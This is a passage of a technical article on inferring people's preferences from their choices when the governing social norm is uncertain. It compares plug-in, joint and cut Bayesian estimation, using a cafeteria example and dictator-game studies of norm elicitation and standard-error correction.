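# Inferring preferences when the social norm is uncertain: plug-in, joint and cut estimation

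## Why a preference estimate depends on the norm it assumes

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Psychologists model it to explain how people understand one another, and AI developers rely on it when they train systems on human choices. People act partly on their own preferences and partly on social norms, so inferring a preference from a choice requires some assumption about the norm. Often the observer has to estimate the norm too, and any error or uncertainty in that estimate carries over into the estimate of the preference. Statisticians have several ways of handling the norm estimate, and these can give quite different preference estimates from the same behaviour.

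Tan and Ong (2019) illustrate the problem with a cafeteria example in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. A visitor to a foreign country watches a diner carry a tray to a return station at the far end of the room. There are no signs, so the visitor can't tell whether the diner likes returning trays or a norm requires it. The visitor learns a lot about the diner's preferences if nobody there expects people to return trays, but almost nothing if everyone returns them and scolds those who don't.

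Let θ (theta) be the preference, meaning whatever the diner would weigh in choosing if no norm applied, such as tidiness or sympathy for the staff. Let φ (phi) be the norm or, more generally, any shared expectation, relationship or rule that also bears on the choice. Y is the behaviour data, here a single returned tray. X is the norm data, which is evidence about the norm from another source, such as a survey in which locals rate how rude it is to leave a tray on the table. Tan and Ong treat norms as common to everyone in a setting and desires as individual, so other people can supply evidence about φ but little about this diner's θ.

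Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible combination of θ and φ before the behaviour is observed. The likelihood, p(Y | θ, φ), is the probability of the observed behaviour Y if those values were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities an observer should hold after seeing the behaviour if the prior and the likelihood are right.

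### The noisy choice rule

The likelihood has to come from some theory of how people choose. The obvious theory, that people always take the option that is best for them, is too brittle. On that theory a diner who likes returning trays never forgets one, so a single slip would rule the liking out for good. The usual repair is to let the probability of an option rise with its utility U, its net value to the person choosing:

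P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b)), with the sum running over every available option b.

β controls how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best one. This choice rule is called softmax or Boltzmann rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers usually treat β as a fixed number that represents how noisy the feedback is overall.

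In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the softmax formula from axioms. The central axiom is that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is on offer, an idea that goes back to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on modeling human choice. Pitis offers the axiom as a standard for designing artificial agents, so the derivation is not evidence that diners choose this way. The derivation also needs at least three options. With only two, return or leave, any increasing function of the difference in utility satisfies the axiom equally well, so the choice of softmax is a convention.

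Two properties of the rule matter when inferring preferences from choices. First, choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, because halving β and doubling every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Calling a diner's liking "strong" therefore means nothing until someone fixes a unit. Second, the rule is known to handle near-identical options badly. If returning and leaving the tray are equally attractive, the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second, identical rack beside the first and counting it as a separate option raises the predicted probability of a return to two thirds, though nothing the diner cares about has changed. An observer who counts options this way will infer too little liking from each returned tray.

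The norm enters through U. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, write the utility of something two people do together as reward minus physical effort minus discomfort, and let the discomfort depend on the relationship:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here I is how intimate the pair are, risk is how exposed the act leaves them to each other, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If two colleagues bite from the same burrito, their discomfort is high, so they must have wanted the burrito badly. A couple would feel less discomfort, so ordinary appetite is enough to explain the same act.

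People do reason like this. Chen and colleagues gave 481 participants sixteen stories about sharing food. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was more formal, and declining to share as stronger evidence of low desire when the pair were close. The full model's predictions correlated at 0.991 with average judgments in this experiment and a companion one with 237 participants. Without the discomfort term, the model's predictions barely changed with the relationship, so it missed the effect. Because the characters were fictional, the result is evidence about how observers reason about desire, but not about how often they are right.

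In the burrito stories, the social context discouraged the act, which made it stronger evidence of a preference. A norm in the cafeteria would encourage the act and make it weaker evidence, by an amount that depends on the numbers.

### One tray, four answers

The probabilities in this example are invented but plausible. Before the diner acts, the visitor assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being a tray-return norm and 0.3 to this diner wanting to return the tray for its own sake. The visitor also assumes that the wish and the norm are independent. Tan and Ong call a model with this structure the Joint Effect model, although participants in their experiment judged desires to depend on norms. The probability that the diner returns the tray is 0.05 with neither wish nor norm, 0.90 with the wish alone, 0.70 with the norm alone and 0.95 with both.

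| Norm? | Wish? | Prior | Chance of a return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.1350 |
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.2450 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.1425 |

The diner returns the tray. If the visitor assumes there is no norm, only the first two rows apply, and the probability of the wish is 0.1350 / (0.0175 + 0.1350), or about 0.89. If the visitor assumes there is a norm, only the last two rows apply, and the probability is 0.1425 / (0.2450 + 0.1425), or about 0.37. The probability started at 0.30, so the same act is strong evidence of the wish under the first assumption and weak evidence under the second.

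A visitor who allows for both a norm and no norm can use all four rows. The two rows with a wish sum to 0.2775 and the whole column sums to 0.54, so the joint estimate of the probability of the wish is about 0.51. The return also raises the probability of a norm from 0.50 to 0.72, since the rows with a norm make up 0.3875 of the 0.54. A return is much more likely where a norm exists (0.775, averaged over diners with and without the wish) than where none does (0.305).

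The fourth answer, the cut answer, keeps the doubt about the norm but doesn't use the observed behaviour to update the norm's probability. The visitor might prefer this if they don't trust the guess that three diners in ten like returning trays and don't want their conclusions about local custom to depend on it. The probability of the norm then stays at 0.50, so the visitor gives equal weight to the answer without the norm (0.89) and the answer with it (0.37), which gives 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.63. This is higher than the joint answer because the joint calculation shifts weight towards the norm, and returning a tray is weaker evidence of a wish to do so when there is a norm.

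How much the four estimates disagree depends heavily on what the diner did. Had the diner left the tray on the table, the estimates would have been 0.04 assuming no norm, 0.07 assuming a norm, 0.05 under joint estimation and 0.05 under cut estimation. Leaving the tray is poor evidence of a wish to return trays, whatever we assume about the norm. The assumption matters most when the norm and the wish would lead to the same act, as they usually do in a well-run cafeteria.

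### The three estimators

The statistical works cited below study this problem in models built from modules, and none of them is about norms. Each module has its own data and parameters, but one module needs a quantity that another has estimated. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, uses an example from epidemiology that relates the prevalence of a virus in 13 countries, from surveys, to the number of cancer cases, from registries. Prevalence has its own survey data, but the cancer figures also depend on it. Similarly, the norm has its own ratings, but behaviour also depends on it.

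Plug-in estimation, or two-stage estimation, boils the norm data down to a single best value φ̂ and then treats it as known:

p(θ | φ̂, Y)

In the cafeteria example, the plug-in estimate is either 0.89 or 0.37. If the norm data put the probability of a norm at 0.49, the best single guess is "no norm" and the estimate is 0.89. At 0.51, it is 0.37. The joint and cut estimates each change by about 0.01 over the same interval. A jump this sharp occurs only when the norm either exists or doesn't; when φ is continuous, a small change in φ̂ usually makes a small change in the estimate of θ. In both cases, as *Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) points out, the estimate of θ does not account for uncertainty about φ.

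The joint posterior is the ordinary Bayesian answer. It treats φ and θ as unknown together and lets both kinds of data bear on both:

p(θ, φ | X, Y) = p(θ | φ, Y) · p(φ | X, Y)

The first factor is the probability of the preference given a particular norm, and the second is how plausible that norm is given everything observed. Summing their product over all values of φ gives the probability of θ alone.

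The cut posterior has the same first factor. In the second, it leaves out the behaviour:

p_cut(θ, φ) = p(θ | φ, Y) · p(φ | X)

The cafeteria calculation used these formulas. It took p(φ | X), which represents what the visitor knew about the norm before the diner stood up, to be even odds.

So the joint and the cut posterior differ in one place only, and Bayes' rule shows what the difference amounts to:

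p(φ | X, Y) ∝ p(φ | X) · p(Y | φ), where p(Y | φ) = ∫ p(Y | θ, φ) p(θ) dθ

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and with only two possible values of θ the integral is a sum.) The extra term p(Y | φ) is the probability of the behaviour under a given norm, averaged over what the person might want. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, call it the feedback term because it carries the second module's influence back to the first. They obtain the cut posterior by deleting this term and rescaling. In the cafeteria example, the term took the values 0.305 and 0.775, and it alone changed the probability of the norm from 0.50 to 0.72 and that of the wish from 0.63 to 0.51.

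The average in that term runs over p(θ), the prior on preferences, so the reliability of the feedback depends on the preference model. If six diners in ten liked returning trays, rather than three, the same return would raise the norm estimate to 0.60 instead of 0.72. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (Kock, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) describes cutting as a method for this situation, in which the analyst trusts the first module and doubts the second.

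Cutting has a price in coherence. Plummer notes that the cut distribution is a valid probability distribution but not a true posterior, and the cafeteria shows what that means in practice. On the visitor's own assumptions the diner returns the tray with probability 0.54 and leaves it with probability 0.46. Average the joint answers for the two outcomes with those weights and the result is 0.30, the probability the visitor started from, as it must be for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule. The cut answers average 0.36. A visitor who plans to use the cut thus expects, before anything has happened, to end up more convinced of the wish than now. Whether that is worse than letting a doubtful guess about preferences rewrite the norm depends on how doubtful the guess is. (The cut is also harder to compute than its formula suggests.)

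### The same problem on a continuous scale

A norm that either exists or doesn't is convenient for a first example, but real norms come in strengths, and real studies have many ratings and many acts. The simplest model with both is linear:

norm ratings: X_i = φ + noise, for i = 1, …, n₁

behaviour: Y_j = θ + φ + noise, for j = 1, …, n₂

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one, so one unit of preference equals one standard deviation of the noise in a single act. In the cafeteria example, φ is how strongly people are expected to return trays, each X_i is one local's rating of that expectation, and each Y_j is how much trouble the diner takes over the tray at one meal. Jacob and colleagues use a model of the same form, borrowed from a 2009 paper by Liu, Bayarri and Berger. In their version, the counterpart of θ is an unknown bias in a second,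 suspect set of measurements.

Suppose there are plenty of data of both kinds, the ratings average 2 and the acts average 3. The preference is then about 1, meaning that the diner goes to somewhat more trouble than the norm requires. An observer who assumes that there is no norm will estimate the preference at 3. One who assumes a norm of strength 4 will estimate it at −1 and conclude that the diner dislikes returning trays. Each unit added to the assumed norm lowers the estimated preference by one unit. If the observer holds φ fixed, observing more meals cannot correct the mistake, because the acts provide information only about the sum θ + φ.

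The model uses the same φ in both lines, so it assumes that a norm which locals rate at 2 pushes behaviour by exactly 2. Jacob and colleagues warn that a parameter shared between modules may mean different things in each, and that analysts should question whether to treat the two as equal. With norms, for example, people may call it very rude to leave a tray but still leave theirs when the room is empty. The ratings then overstate the pressure the diner was under, and the preference estimate comes out too low.

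## Measuring the norm first: how plug-in estimation is done

A norm that locals rate at 2 may not shift anyone's behaviour by exactly 2. Behavioural economists therefore measure the norm with ratings, then estimate from people's choices how much weight a rating carries. This is plug-in estimation because the ratings stay fixed throughout. Krupka and Weber introduced a way of collecting the ratings in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). According to *Experimental methods*, a review of the field by Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), researchers have adopted and tested this method more widely than any other.

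Krupka and Weber complained that economists usually brought in norms after the fact, to interpret behaviour that was otherwise hard to explain. They wanted to measure the norm separately and use it to predict what people would do.

### Paying raters to agree

They used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the decider can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, but a decider who wants to end up with $8 has to give $2 in the first and take $3 in the second.

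The 199 raters read about the games but did not play them. Each labelled every possible act in one version as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. A rater earned an extra $5 or $10 if their label for one randomly drawn act matched the most common label in the session. Raters therefore had to guess which label the others would choose most often, and Krupka and Weber assumed that a shared sense of what is proper would be the easiest thing to agree on. They left out a neutral label because raters might converge on it for reasons unrelated to the norm.

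The four labels score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and an act's mean score, N(a), serves as the norm estimate φ̂ for that act. Ending up with $8 scored −0.44 by giving and −0.67 by taking. The mean then goes into a utility function beside the money:

U(a) = b·π(a) + g·N(a)

Here π(a) is the number of dollars the decider keeps, b is the weight on a dollar, and g is the weight on one unit of appropriateness. Someone with g = 0 ignores the norm and keeps everything. Krupka and Weber used this utility in the softmax rule and fitted it to the choices of 106 other people, who played for real money. With the reliability β absorbed into the weights, the estimates were b = 0.656 and g = 1.858, so an extra dollar multiplies the odds of choosing an act by about 1.9 and an extra unit of appropriateness multiplies them by about 6.4. The appropriateness scale spans two units, so a decider would give up 2g/b, or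 $5.66, to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

A decider who splits the $10 evenly instead of keeping it all gives up $5, which lowers utility by 3.28 units. In the standard version, the even split is rated 1.67 units more appropriate, which adds 3.10 units of utility. This is slightly less than the loss, so the model puts the odds of an even split against keeping everything at 0.84 to 1. In the bully version, the ratings differ by 1.83, which adds 3.40 units of utility and raises the odds to 1.13 to 1. In the actual data, 8 people split evenly and 16 kept everything in the standard version, compared with 18 and 16 in the bully version. The model correctly predicts the direction of the change but overstates how many people split evenly in the standard version.

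### What the norm does to the estimated preference

In this model people give only because the norm tells them to, so it can't be used to measure how much of their giving is kindness. Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, added a preference about the other person's payoff. They recruited 399 people online to make choices and another 199 to rate the options. Each chooser faced 45 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In a third of the choices, the chooser would end up ahead of the partner under both options. In another third the chooser would end up behind, and in the rest the choice decided who was ahead. Most of the choices came from an earlier study by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk. Carpenter and Robbett added six in which a small sacrifice would help the partner a lot, because they expected money and the norm to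 conflict most there. The raters scored both options in each choice using Krupka and Weber's method.

About half the choosers also had an excuse for being selfish. Before they decided, the computer might pick the option that paid them more, so a selfish outcome did not prove that they had chosen it. A separate group of raters judged the options with this rule in mind.

The utility of an option X is now

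U(X) = (1 − w)·(own payoff) + w·(partner's payoff) + g·N(X)

The weight w takes one value when the chooser is ahead and another when behind, and these two values are the preference θ. A chooser with weight w will give up w/(1 − w) dollars to raise the partner's payoff by $1 if the two options are equally appropriate.

Carpenter and Robbett first treated all the choosers as one representative person and fitted the model with and without the norm term. Without the term, this person gives up about $0.52 to raise a worse-off partner's payoff by $1. Adding the term lowers that amount to about $0.32, and the person would also pay roughly $0.80 to $1 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. If the model with the norm term is right, nearly two fifths of the apparent concern for the worse off was compliance with a norm.

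The evidence for the drop is stronger where choosers had an excuse. There the weight on a worse-off partner fell from 0.339 to 0.216 (p < 0.001), or from $0.51 to $0.28 per dollar. Without the excuse it fell from 0.336 to 0.263, or from $0.51 to $0.36, and the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The stricter of two tests for including the norm term in the model supported including it only in the excuse condition.

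The weight on a better-off partner did not fall in either condition, because the norm could not account for any generosity when the chooser was behind. In that case, raters scored keeping the money slightly higher than a helpful sacrifice, by 0.28. When the chooser was ahead, they scored the sacrifice 0.82 higher on average. Kindness and the norm then both favor the sacrifice, so a model without the norm attributes all of it to kindness.

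Carpenter and Robbett then let choosers differ. A finite mixture model assumes a small number of types, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and the size of each type together. Three types fitted best, with or without the norm. These are the results for choosers without an excuse:

| Type, before the norm goes in | Share | Weight on a worse-off partner, norm left out | Same weight, norm included | Weight on the norm (g) |
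|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | 52% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Moderate altruists | 42% | 0.10 | −0.08 | 54 |
| Averse to being behind | 6% | −0.11 | −0.51 | 119 |

The last row represents about eleven people, and none of its three weights differs reliably from zero. Once the model includes the norm, the moderate altruists have no detectable concern for a worse-off partner and a strong attachment to the norm, so Carpenter and Robbett rename them norm followers. They still put a small positive weight, 0.04, on the payoff of a partner who is better off, which looks more like a taste for efficiency than sympathy. The strong altruists hardly change. The two groups differ less when choosers have an excuse, because the strong altruists then respond to the norm too and their weight falls from 0.55 to 0.45. In the journal version of the paper, *Measuring socially appropriate social preferences*,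 Carpenter and Robbett (2024) describe the strong altruists as only marginally concerned with norms.

From the same choices, a model without the norm therefore classifies two fifths of these people as mildly kind, while a model with the norm classifies them as norm followers. The difference matters because a mildly kind person would keep giving where no norm applied, but a norm follower would stop.

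### Could it all be norm-following?

Perhaps every chooser was only following a norm, but they disagreed about what it was. The estimated weights on the partner's payoff would then reflect that disagreement, and θ would not be a preference. Carpenter and Robbett tested this by simulating the choices of the 199 raters, assuming that each would choose whichever option he or she had rated as more appropriate.

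When the model omits the norm, these simulated choosers appear highly altruistic. Their weight on a worse-off partner is 0.98 without the excuse and 0.88 with it, against about 0.34 for the real choosers. Adding the mean ratings lowers the simulated weights to 0.05 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. The real choosers' weights stay above 0.2, so these choosers were not purely following the norm.

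The simulation also provides a check on plug-in estimation. The choosers are simulated to have no preference about payoffs, and in the choices where they are ahead, the plug-in estimate of that preference is close to zero. But the simulation rules out only the extreme case. Someone may care about the partner and also see the norm differently from the average rater, and the estimated preference will then include part of that difference. The raters were also trying to match one another, so their ratings are not purely their own views.

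### What gets lost in the average

Krupka and Weber's own data show how much a mean can leave out. In the standard game, giving away $4 and giving away all $10 have nearly the same mean rating:

| Act | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $4 | 3% | 30% | 61% | 7% | 0.14 |
| Give $10 | 26% | 13% | 18% | 43% | 0.18 |

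Most raters thought giving $4 was somewhat appropriate, but they split into two sharply opposed camps over giving $10. The choice model still treats the two acts as almost equally proper. Carpenter and Robbett's simulated choosers split in a similar way over what to do for a partner who is already better off. Without the excuse, 56% behaved as if it were proper to help and 44% as if it were proper to narrow the gap, even by lowering the partner's payoff. The average rating in those choices is mild partly because the two opposed norms cancel out.

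Charness and colleagues distinguish between people who are unsure what the norm is and groups who hold different norms. Either can produce a spread of ratings, and the standard method does not show which did. Newer methods are meant to tell them apart. In one they describe, by Panizza and co-workers, participants draw as many separate norms as they think exist in a population. For the dictator game, they reported four or five on average. In another, by Schmidt, raters spread 100 tokens over the four labels to show how sure they are. Schmidt found that people comply less when the norm is uncertain. If so, a model that includes only the mean rating leaves out something that affects behaviour, and researchers who use it may mistake uncertainty about the norm for a weak preference.

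Sampling error is a more ordinary problem. The 107 ratings of giving away $10 have a standard deviation of about 0.83, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.08. Krupka and Weber account for this by redrawing both the ratings and the choices at random 1,000 times and refitting the model each time, so the standard error of $0.49 on their $5.66 estimate includes noise from the raters. Carpenter and Robbett cluster their standard errors by chooser to allow for the similarity among one person's 45 choices. But they treat the mean ratings as known and describe no correction for having only about 100 raters in each condition, so their stated uncertainty leaves out a source of error whose size depends on the numbers of raters and choices.

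Redrawing the raters accounts only for sampling error. Each new sample of ratings still enters the model as a single mean, which doesn't show that the raters were split into two camps on giving $10. And if the question misled the raters, every new sample contains the same mistake.

### Different methods give different norms

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, tested how much the question matters. They assigned each of 751 Americans to one of five methods and one of Krupka and Weber's two games. One group, the evaluators, said how socially appropriate they believed each act to be, with no bonus. Two groups guessed the evaluators' most common answer, one with a bonus and one without. The last two groups did Krupka and Weber's matching task, again with and without a bonus.

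Raters judged taking less appropriate than giving under all five methods, but the size of the gap varied. For acts that left the decider with more than half the money, the average gap was 0.22 in the paid matching task, 0.36 among people paid to guess the evaluators' answers and 0.43 among the evaluators themselves. Almost half the people in the matching task misunderstood it at first, compared with fewer than one in ten evaluators. Huffman and colleagues suspect that the gap shrinks when raters have to guess other people's guesses, because they then rely on the payoffs, which are identical in the two games. Paying a bonus made no detectable difference.

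If a method shrank all ratings in the same proportion, g would rise to compensate and the preference estimate would not change, although the price of going from very inappropriate to very appropriate would. But here the methods diverged on acts that favoured the decider and showed no reliable difference in the gap on the others. A single coefficient cannot correct for a distortion that varies between acts, so some of the error can end up in the preference estimate.

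It is hard to say which method is best. Huffman and colleagues used each set of ratings to predict the 106 choices from 2013. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the evaluators' ratings scored 417.8, the new paid matching ratings 419.6, and the worst of the six sets 422.5. These differences are small, and Charness and colleagues summarise a comparison by Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough in which the matching task predicted behaviour best.

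One worry about unpaid opinions is that people will say what sounds good. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022), in *Measuring Norms*, gave respondents a motive to do so in a variant of the dictator game, and found a small and statistically non-significant effect. Huffman and colleagues still advise caution where norms are controversial, because personal opinion and the general view are more likely to differ there.

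The raters' own role in the game seems to make little difference. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, obtained stable ratings from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, which supports the usual practice of using separate raters. The group whose opinion raters try to match matters more. For tipping and punctuality, where customs vary between countries, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, had some participants match a person from their own university and others a person defined by birthplace. A researcher has to decide whose norm the chooser probably had in mind, because a larger sample will not correct for choosing the wrong group.

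### The case for plug-in

For well-understood norms, the method is cheap and reasonably dependable. Carpenter and Robbett cannot have paid raters more than about $1,600 in total, even if every rater won the bonus. When Huffman and colleagues repeated the paid matching task with an online sample instead of students, only 3 of the 22 ratings differed significantly from the 2013 ratings.

Researchers can also use ratings to explain choices that others have collected. Krupka and Weber's raters judged a game from an earlier experiment in which the decider could leave with the $10 without the stranger ever finding out. That option had cut average giving by about half. Raters scored leaving at −0.07, against −0.80 for staying and keeping the $10 in the standard game, so leaving was a much more acceptable way to be selfish. The estimated price of complying with the norm was $5.68 in those data, almost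 the same as in Krupka and Weber's own experiment, but only $2.67 in data from a third experiment.

Plug-in estimation is also easy to inspect. The norm is a table of mean ratings, and a critic who thinks the raters misjudged an act can change its number and fit the model again. N(a) remains the raters' mean rating of the act regardless of what the choosers do, so a mistaken theory of the choosers' preferences cannot distort it.

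That independence also means that predictions based on the norm can turn out to be wrong. From the ratings alone, Krupka and Weber predicted that the bully game would produce more even splits than the standard game and that, among people who kept more than half, a larger share would keep everything. Leaving aside the few who gave away more than half, even splits rose from 17% in the standard game to 37% in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, the share keeping everything rose from 40% to 52%.

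## Overconfidence and bias when the norm is treated as known

Krupka and Weber allowed for sampling error in their ratings, but plain plug-in estimation treats the ratings as exact, so the preference estimate looks more precise than it is. The estimate can also be biased, meaning wrong on average in a particular direction, and correcting for overconfidence does not remove that bias.

### The missing variance

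An observer who doesn't know the norm has two reasons to be unsure of the preference: behaviour is noisy even when the norm is known, and the norm itself is in doubt. The law of total variance adds the two together:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | φ)] + Var(E[θ | φ])

All means and variances here are conditional on the data X and Y. The first term is the uncertainty about θ that would remain if the norm φ were known, averaged over the plausible values of φ. The second is how much the best estimate of θ varies across those values.

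The proof is short. Write m(φ) for E[θ | φ], the best estimate at a given norm, and m for the overall mean. Then

θ − m = [θ − m(φ)] + [m(φ) − m]

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the two terms of the law, one from each bracket, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because, at any given φ, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant.

Plug-in estimation replaces the range of φ with a single value φ̂, so the second term is zero. This leaves Var(θ | φ̂), which equals the first term whenever Var(θ | φ) is the same at every φ, as it is in the linear cafeteria model.

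Suppose 25 locals rate the tray norm in that model, the observer watches the diner at 400 meals, and the priors on φ and θ are flat. The mean rating has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, and so does φ given the ratings. At a given φ, the estimate of θ is the average act minus φ, with a variance of 1/400, or 0.0025. Each unit added to φ lowers this estimate by one unit, so uncertainty about φ adds its full variance of 0.04. The total variance is 0.0425, which makes the correct standard error 0.206, whereas plug-in estimation gives 0.05 because it treats φ as known.

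A 95% interval based on a standard error of 0.05 extends 0.098 on either side of the estimate, which is less than half the true standard error. If the observer repeated the study many times with new raters and new meals, about 37% of these intervals would contain the true preference.

| Meals observed | Standard error from plug-in | Correct standard error | Share of "95%" intervals containing the truth |
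|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.283 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.224 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.206 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 8% |

More meals make the overconfidence worse because they shrink only the part of the error that plug-in reports. The mean rating is typically off by about 0.2 however many meals are observed, and all of that error carries over to the preference estimate. After 10,000 meals, the observer knows the sum θ + φ almost exactly but still knows θ only to within about 0.2. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, depends here only on the number of meals per rating, so it would also be 37% with 250 locals and 4,000 meals.

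Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, found losses of this kind in a more realistic setting. A latent trait is an attitude that researchers can't observe directly and infer from survey answers, such as how strongly each diner feels the tray norm. In the first step, they estimate how each answer depends on the attitude behind it. In the second, they hold those estimates fixed and estimate how one attitude depends on another. They knew the true relationship because they simulated the data, with 1,000 datasets in each of 48 settings.

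When one attitude explained 40% of the variation in the other, the second step's uncertainty made up only 25% to 30% of the variance of the estimate. Nominal 95% intervals that left out the first step's share contained the truth in 65% to 74% of the datasets. With 1,000 people, intervals that included it contained the truth in 93% to 96% of the datasets. The coverage of the incomplete intervals was about equally poor with 200 people and with 1,000. That fits the cafeteria arithmetic, since the same people supplied the data for both steps and a bigger sample left the ratio unchanged.

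### Correcting the standard error

In econometrics, a generated regressor is a quantity that one model estimates and another uses as data. The classic paper is Pagan (1984), *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*. Generated regressors came up often in macroeconomics, where models include "surprise" terms for unexpected events, and a researcher has to estimate the expectation first. *Econometric Issues in Macroeconomic Models with Generated Regressors* (Oxley and McAleer, 1993) reviews that literature.

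Murphy and Topel (1985) pointed out that hypothesis tests which ignore the first stage's sampling error are biased even in large samples, and they supplied a general correction. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, gives it in this form:

V = V₂ + V₂ (C V₁ Cᵀ − R V₁ Cᵀ − C V₁ Rᵀ) V₂

Every symbol is a number if there is one norm parameter and one preference, and a matrix if there are several of each. The superscript ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. L₁ is the log-likelihood of the ratings, and L₂ is the log-likelihood of the choices.

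- V₁ is the variance of the norm estimate, from the ratings alone.
- V₂ is the variance of the preference estimate that the second stage reports when it holds the norm fixed.
- C is the expected product of two slopes of L₂, one with respect to θ and one with respect to φ. V₂C is how far the preference estimate moves, ignoring the sign, when the norm estimate is off by one unit.
- R is the expected product of the slope of L₂ with respect to θ and the slope of L₁ with respect to φ. It picks up any noise that the ratings and the choices have in common.

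If the raters and the choosers are separate samples, they have no noise in common. R is then zero and the formula shrinks to

V = V₂ + V₂ C V₁ Cᵀ V₂

In the cafeteria, V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.0025 and C is 400, so V₂C is 1 and the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.04, the same total as before. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, write the separate-samples case in terms of the ratio between the two sample sizes. In those terms, with 16 meals per rating, the correct variance is 1 + 16 = 17 times the plug-in variance.

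The terms in R matter when the same people rate the norm and provide the behavior data. Suppose 100 diners with the same preference each give one rating and return one tray, and the noise in a diner's rating has correlation r with the noise in their behavior. For example, a diner in a fussy mood may rate the norm as stricter and also take more trouble. The formula then gives a variance of (2 − 2r)/100, while the plug-in variance is 1/100. The plug-in variance is half the true variance at r = 0, correct at r = 0.5, and too large above that. A shared sample can therefore make plug-in less overconfident, but a researcher can't know by how much without estimating R.

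Hardin works through an example with 100 people who applied for a credit card. One model predicts whether each application will succeed. A second uses that predicted probability, along with age, income and monthly spending, to explain how many derogatory reports an applicant has. The uncorrected standard error on the predicted probability is 3.7, and the Murphy–Topel formula raises it to 10.8. The correction also affects variables that the first model never used. The association between higher spending and fewer derogatory reports has a p-value of 0.001 before the correction and 0.106 after it.

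Hardin proposes a "sandwich" estimator, which does not require the assumed probability distributions to be correct. It gives a smaller standard error for spending, with a p-value of about 0.02. Both methods are legitimate, but with 100 applicants they give different answers on whether spending is significant at the usual 5% level. In Hardin's simulations, both had close to their stated coverage when the models were correct, and the sandwich estimator did better when the amount of noise depended on one of the explanatory variables.

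Few people now work out these matrices by hand. The economist Marc Bellemare's blog post *Generated Regressors, or Why Regressing on x̂ Can Be a Problem* recommends bootstrapping the whole procedure instead. Krupka and Weber did this by redrawing both raters and choosers. Redrawing only the choosers would reproduce the plug-in standard error.

Pompe and colleagues refit both stages many times, each time giving every data point a new random weight. When the ratings and choices come from separate samples, they draw a separate set of weights for each. They prove that the resulting intervals have the advertised coverage in large samples even if the models are wrong. But this guarantee is for the value that the two-stage estimate converges to as data accumulate, so it does not extend to the true preference if the two differ.

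### How noise in the ratings becomes bias

In the cafeteria model, the estimate was right on average because the mean rating was as likely to be too high as too low and the model fixed the weight of the norm at one. Behavioural economists usually compare many acts, each with its own rating, and estimate the weight from the choices. Rating errors then bias the estimates as well as adding uncertainty.

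Suppose acts differ in how appropriate they are, φ, and in how well they pay, p. Both variables have a variance of one, and their correlation is 0.6, so more appropriate acts tend to pay better. People's inclination towards an act is 0.50φ + 0.30p plus noise. The researcher observes p exactly but has only a rating of the norm, X = φ + error. The error has a variance of 0.25, so the rating's reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8, which most survey researchers would accept.

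Even with unlimited data, a regression of behaviour on the rating and the payoff gives coefficients of about 0.36 and 0.38 instead of the true values of 0.50 and 0.30. The researcher would conclude that people care slightly more about money than about the norm, when the norm's effect is actually much larger.

The norm's coefficient falls by more than the reliability alone would suggest, because the norm is correlated with payoff. Payoff accounts for 0.6², or 0.36, of the norm's variance, so the regression can use only the remaining 0.64 to separate their effects. The ratings add 0.25 of error variance, so the norm makes up 0.64/0.89, or 72%, of the variation in the ratings that payoff doesn't explain. The norm's coefficient therefore falls from 0.50 to 72% of that, or 0.36. Because of the correlation, payoff's coefficient now includes part of the norm's effect, and it rises by 0.6 times the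 lost 0.14, or about 0.08.

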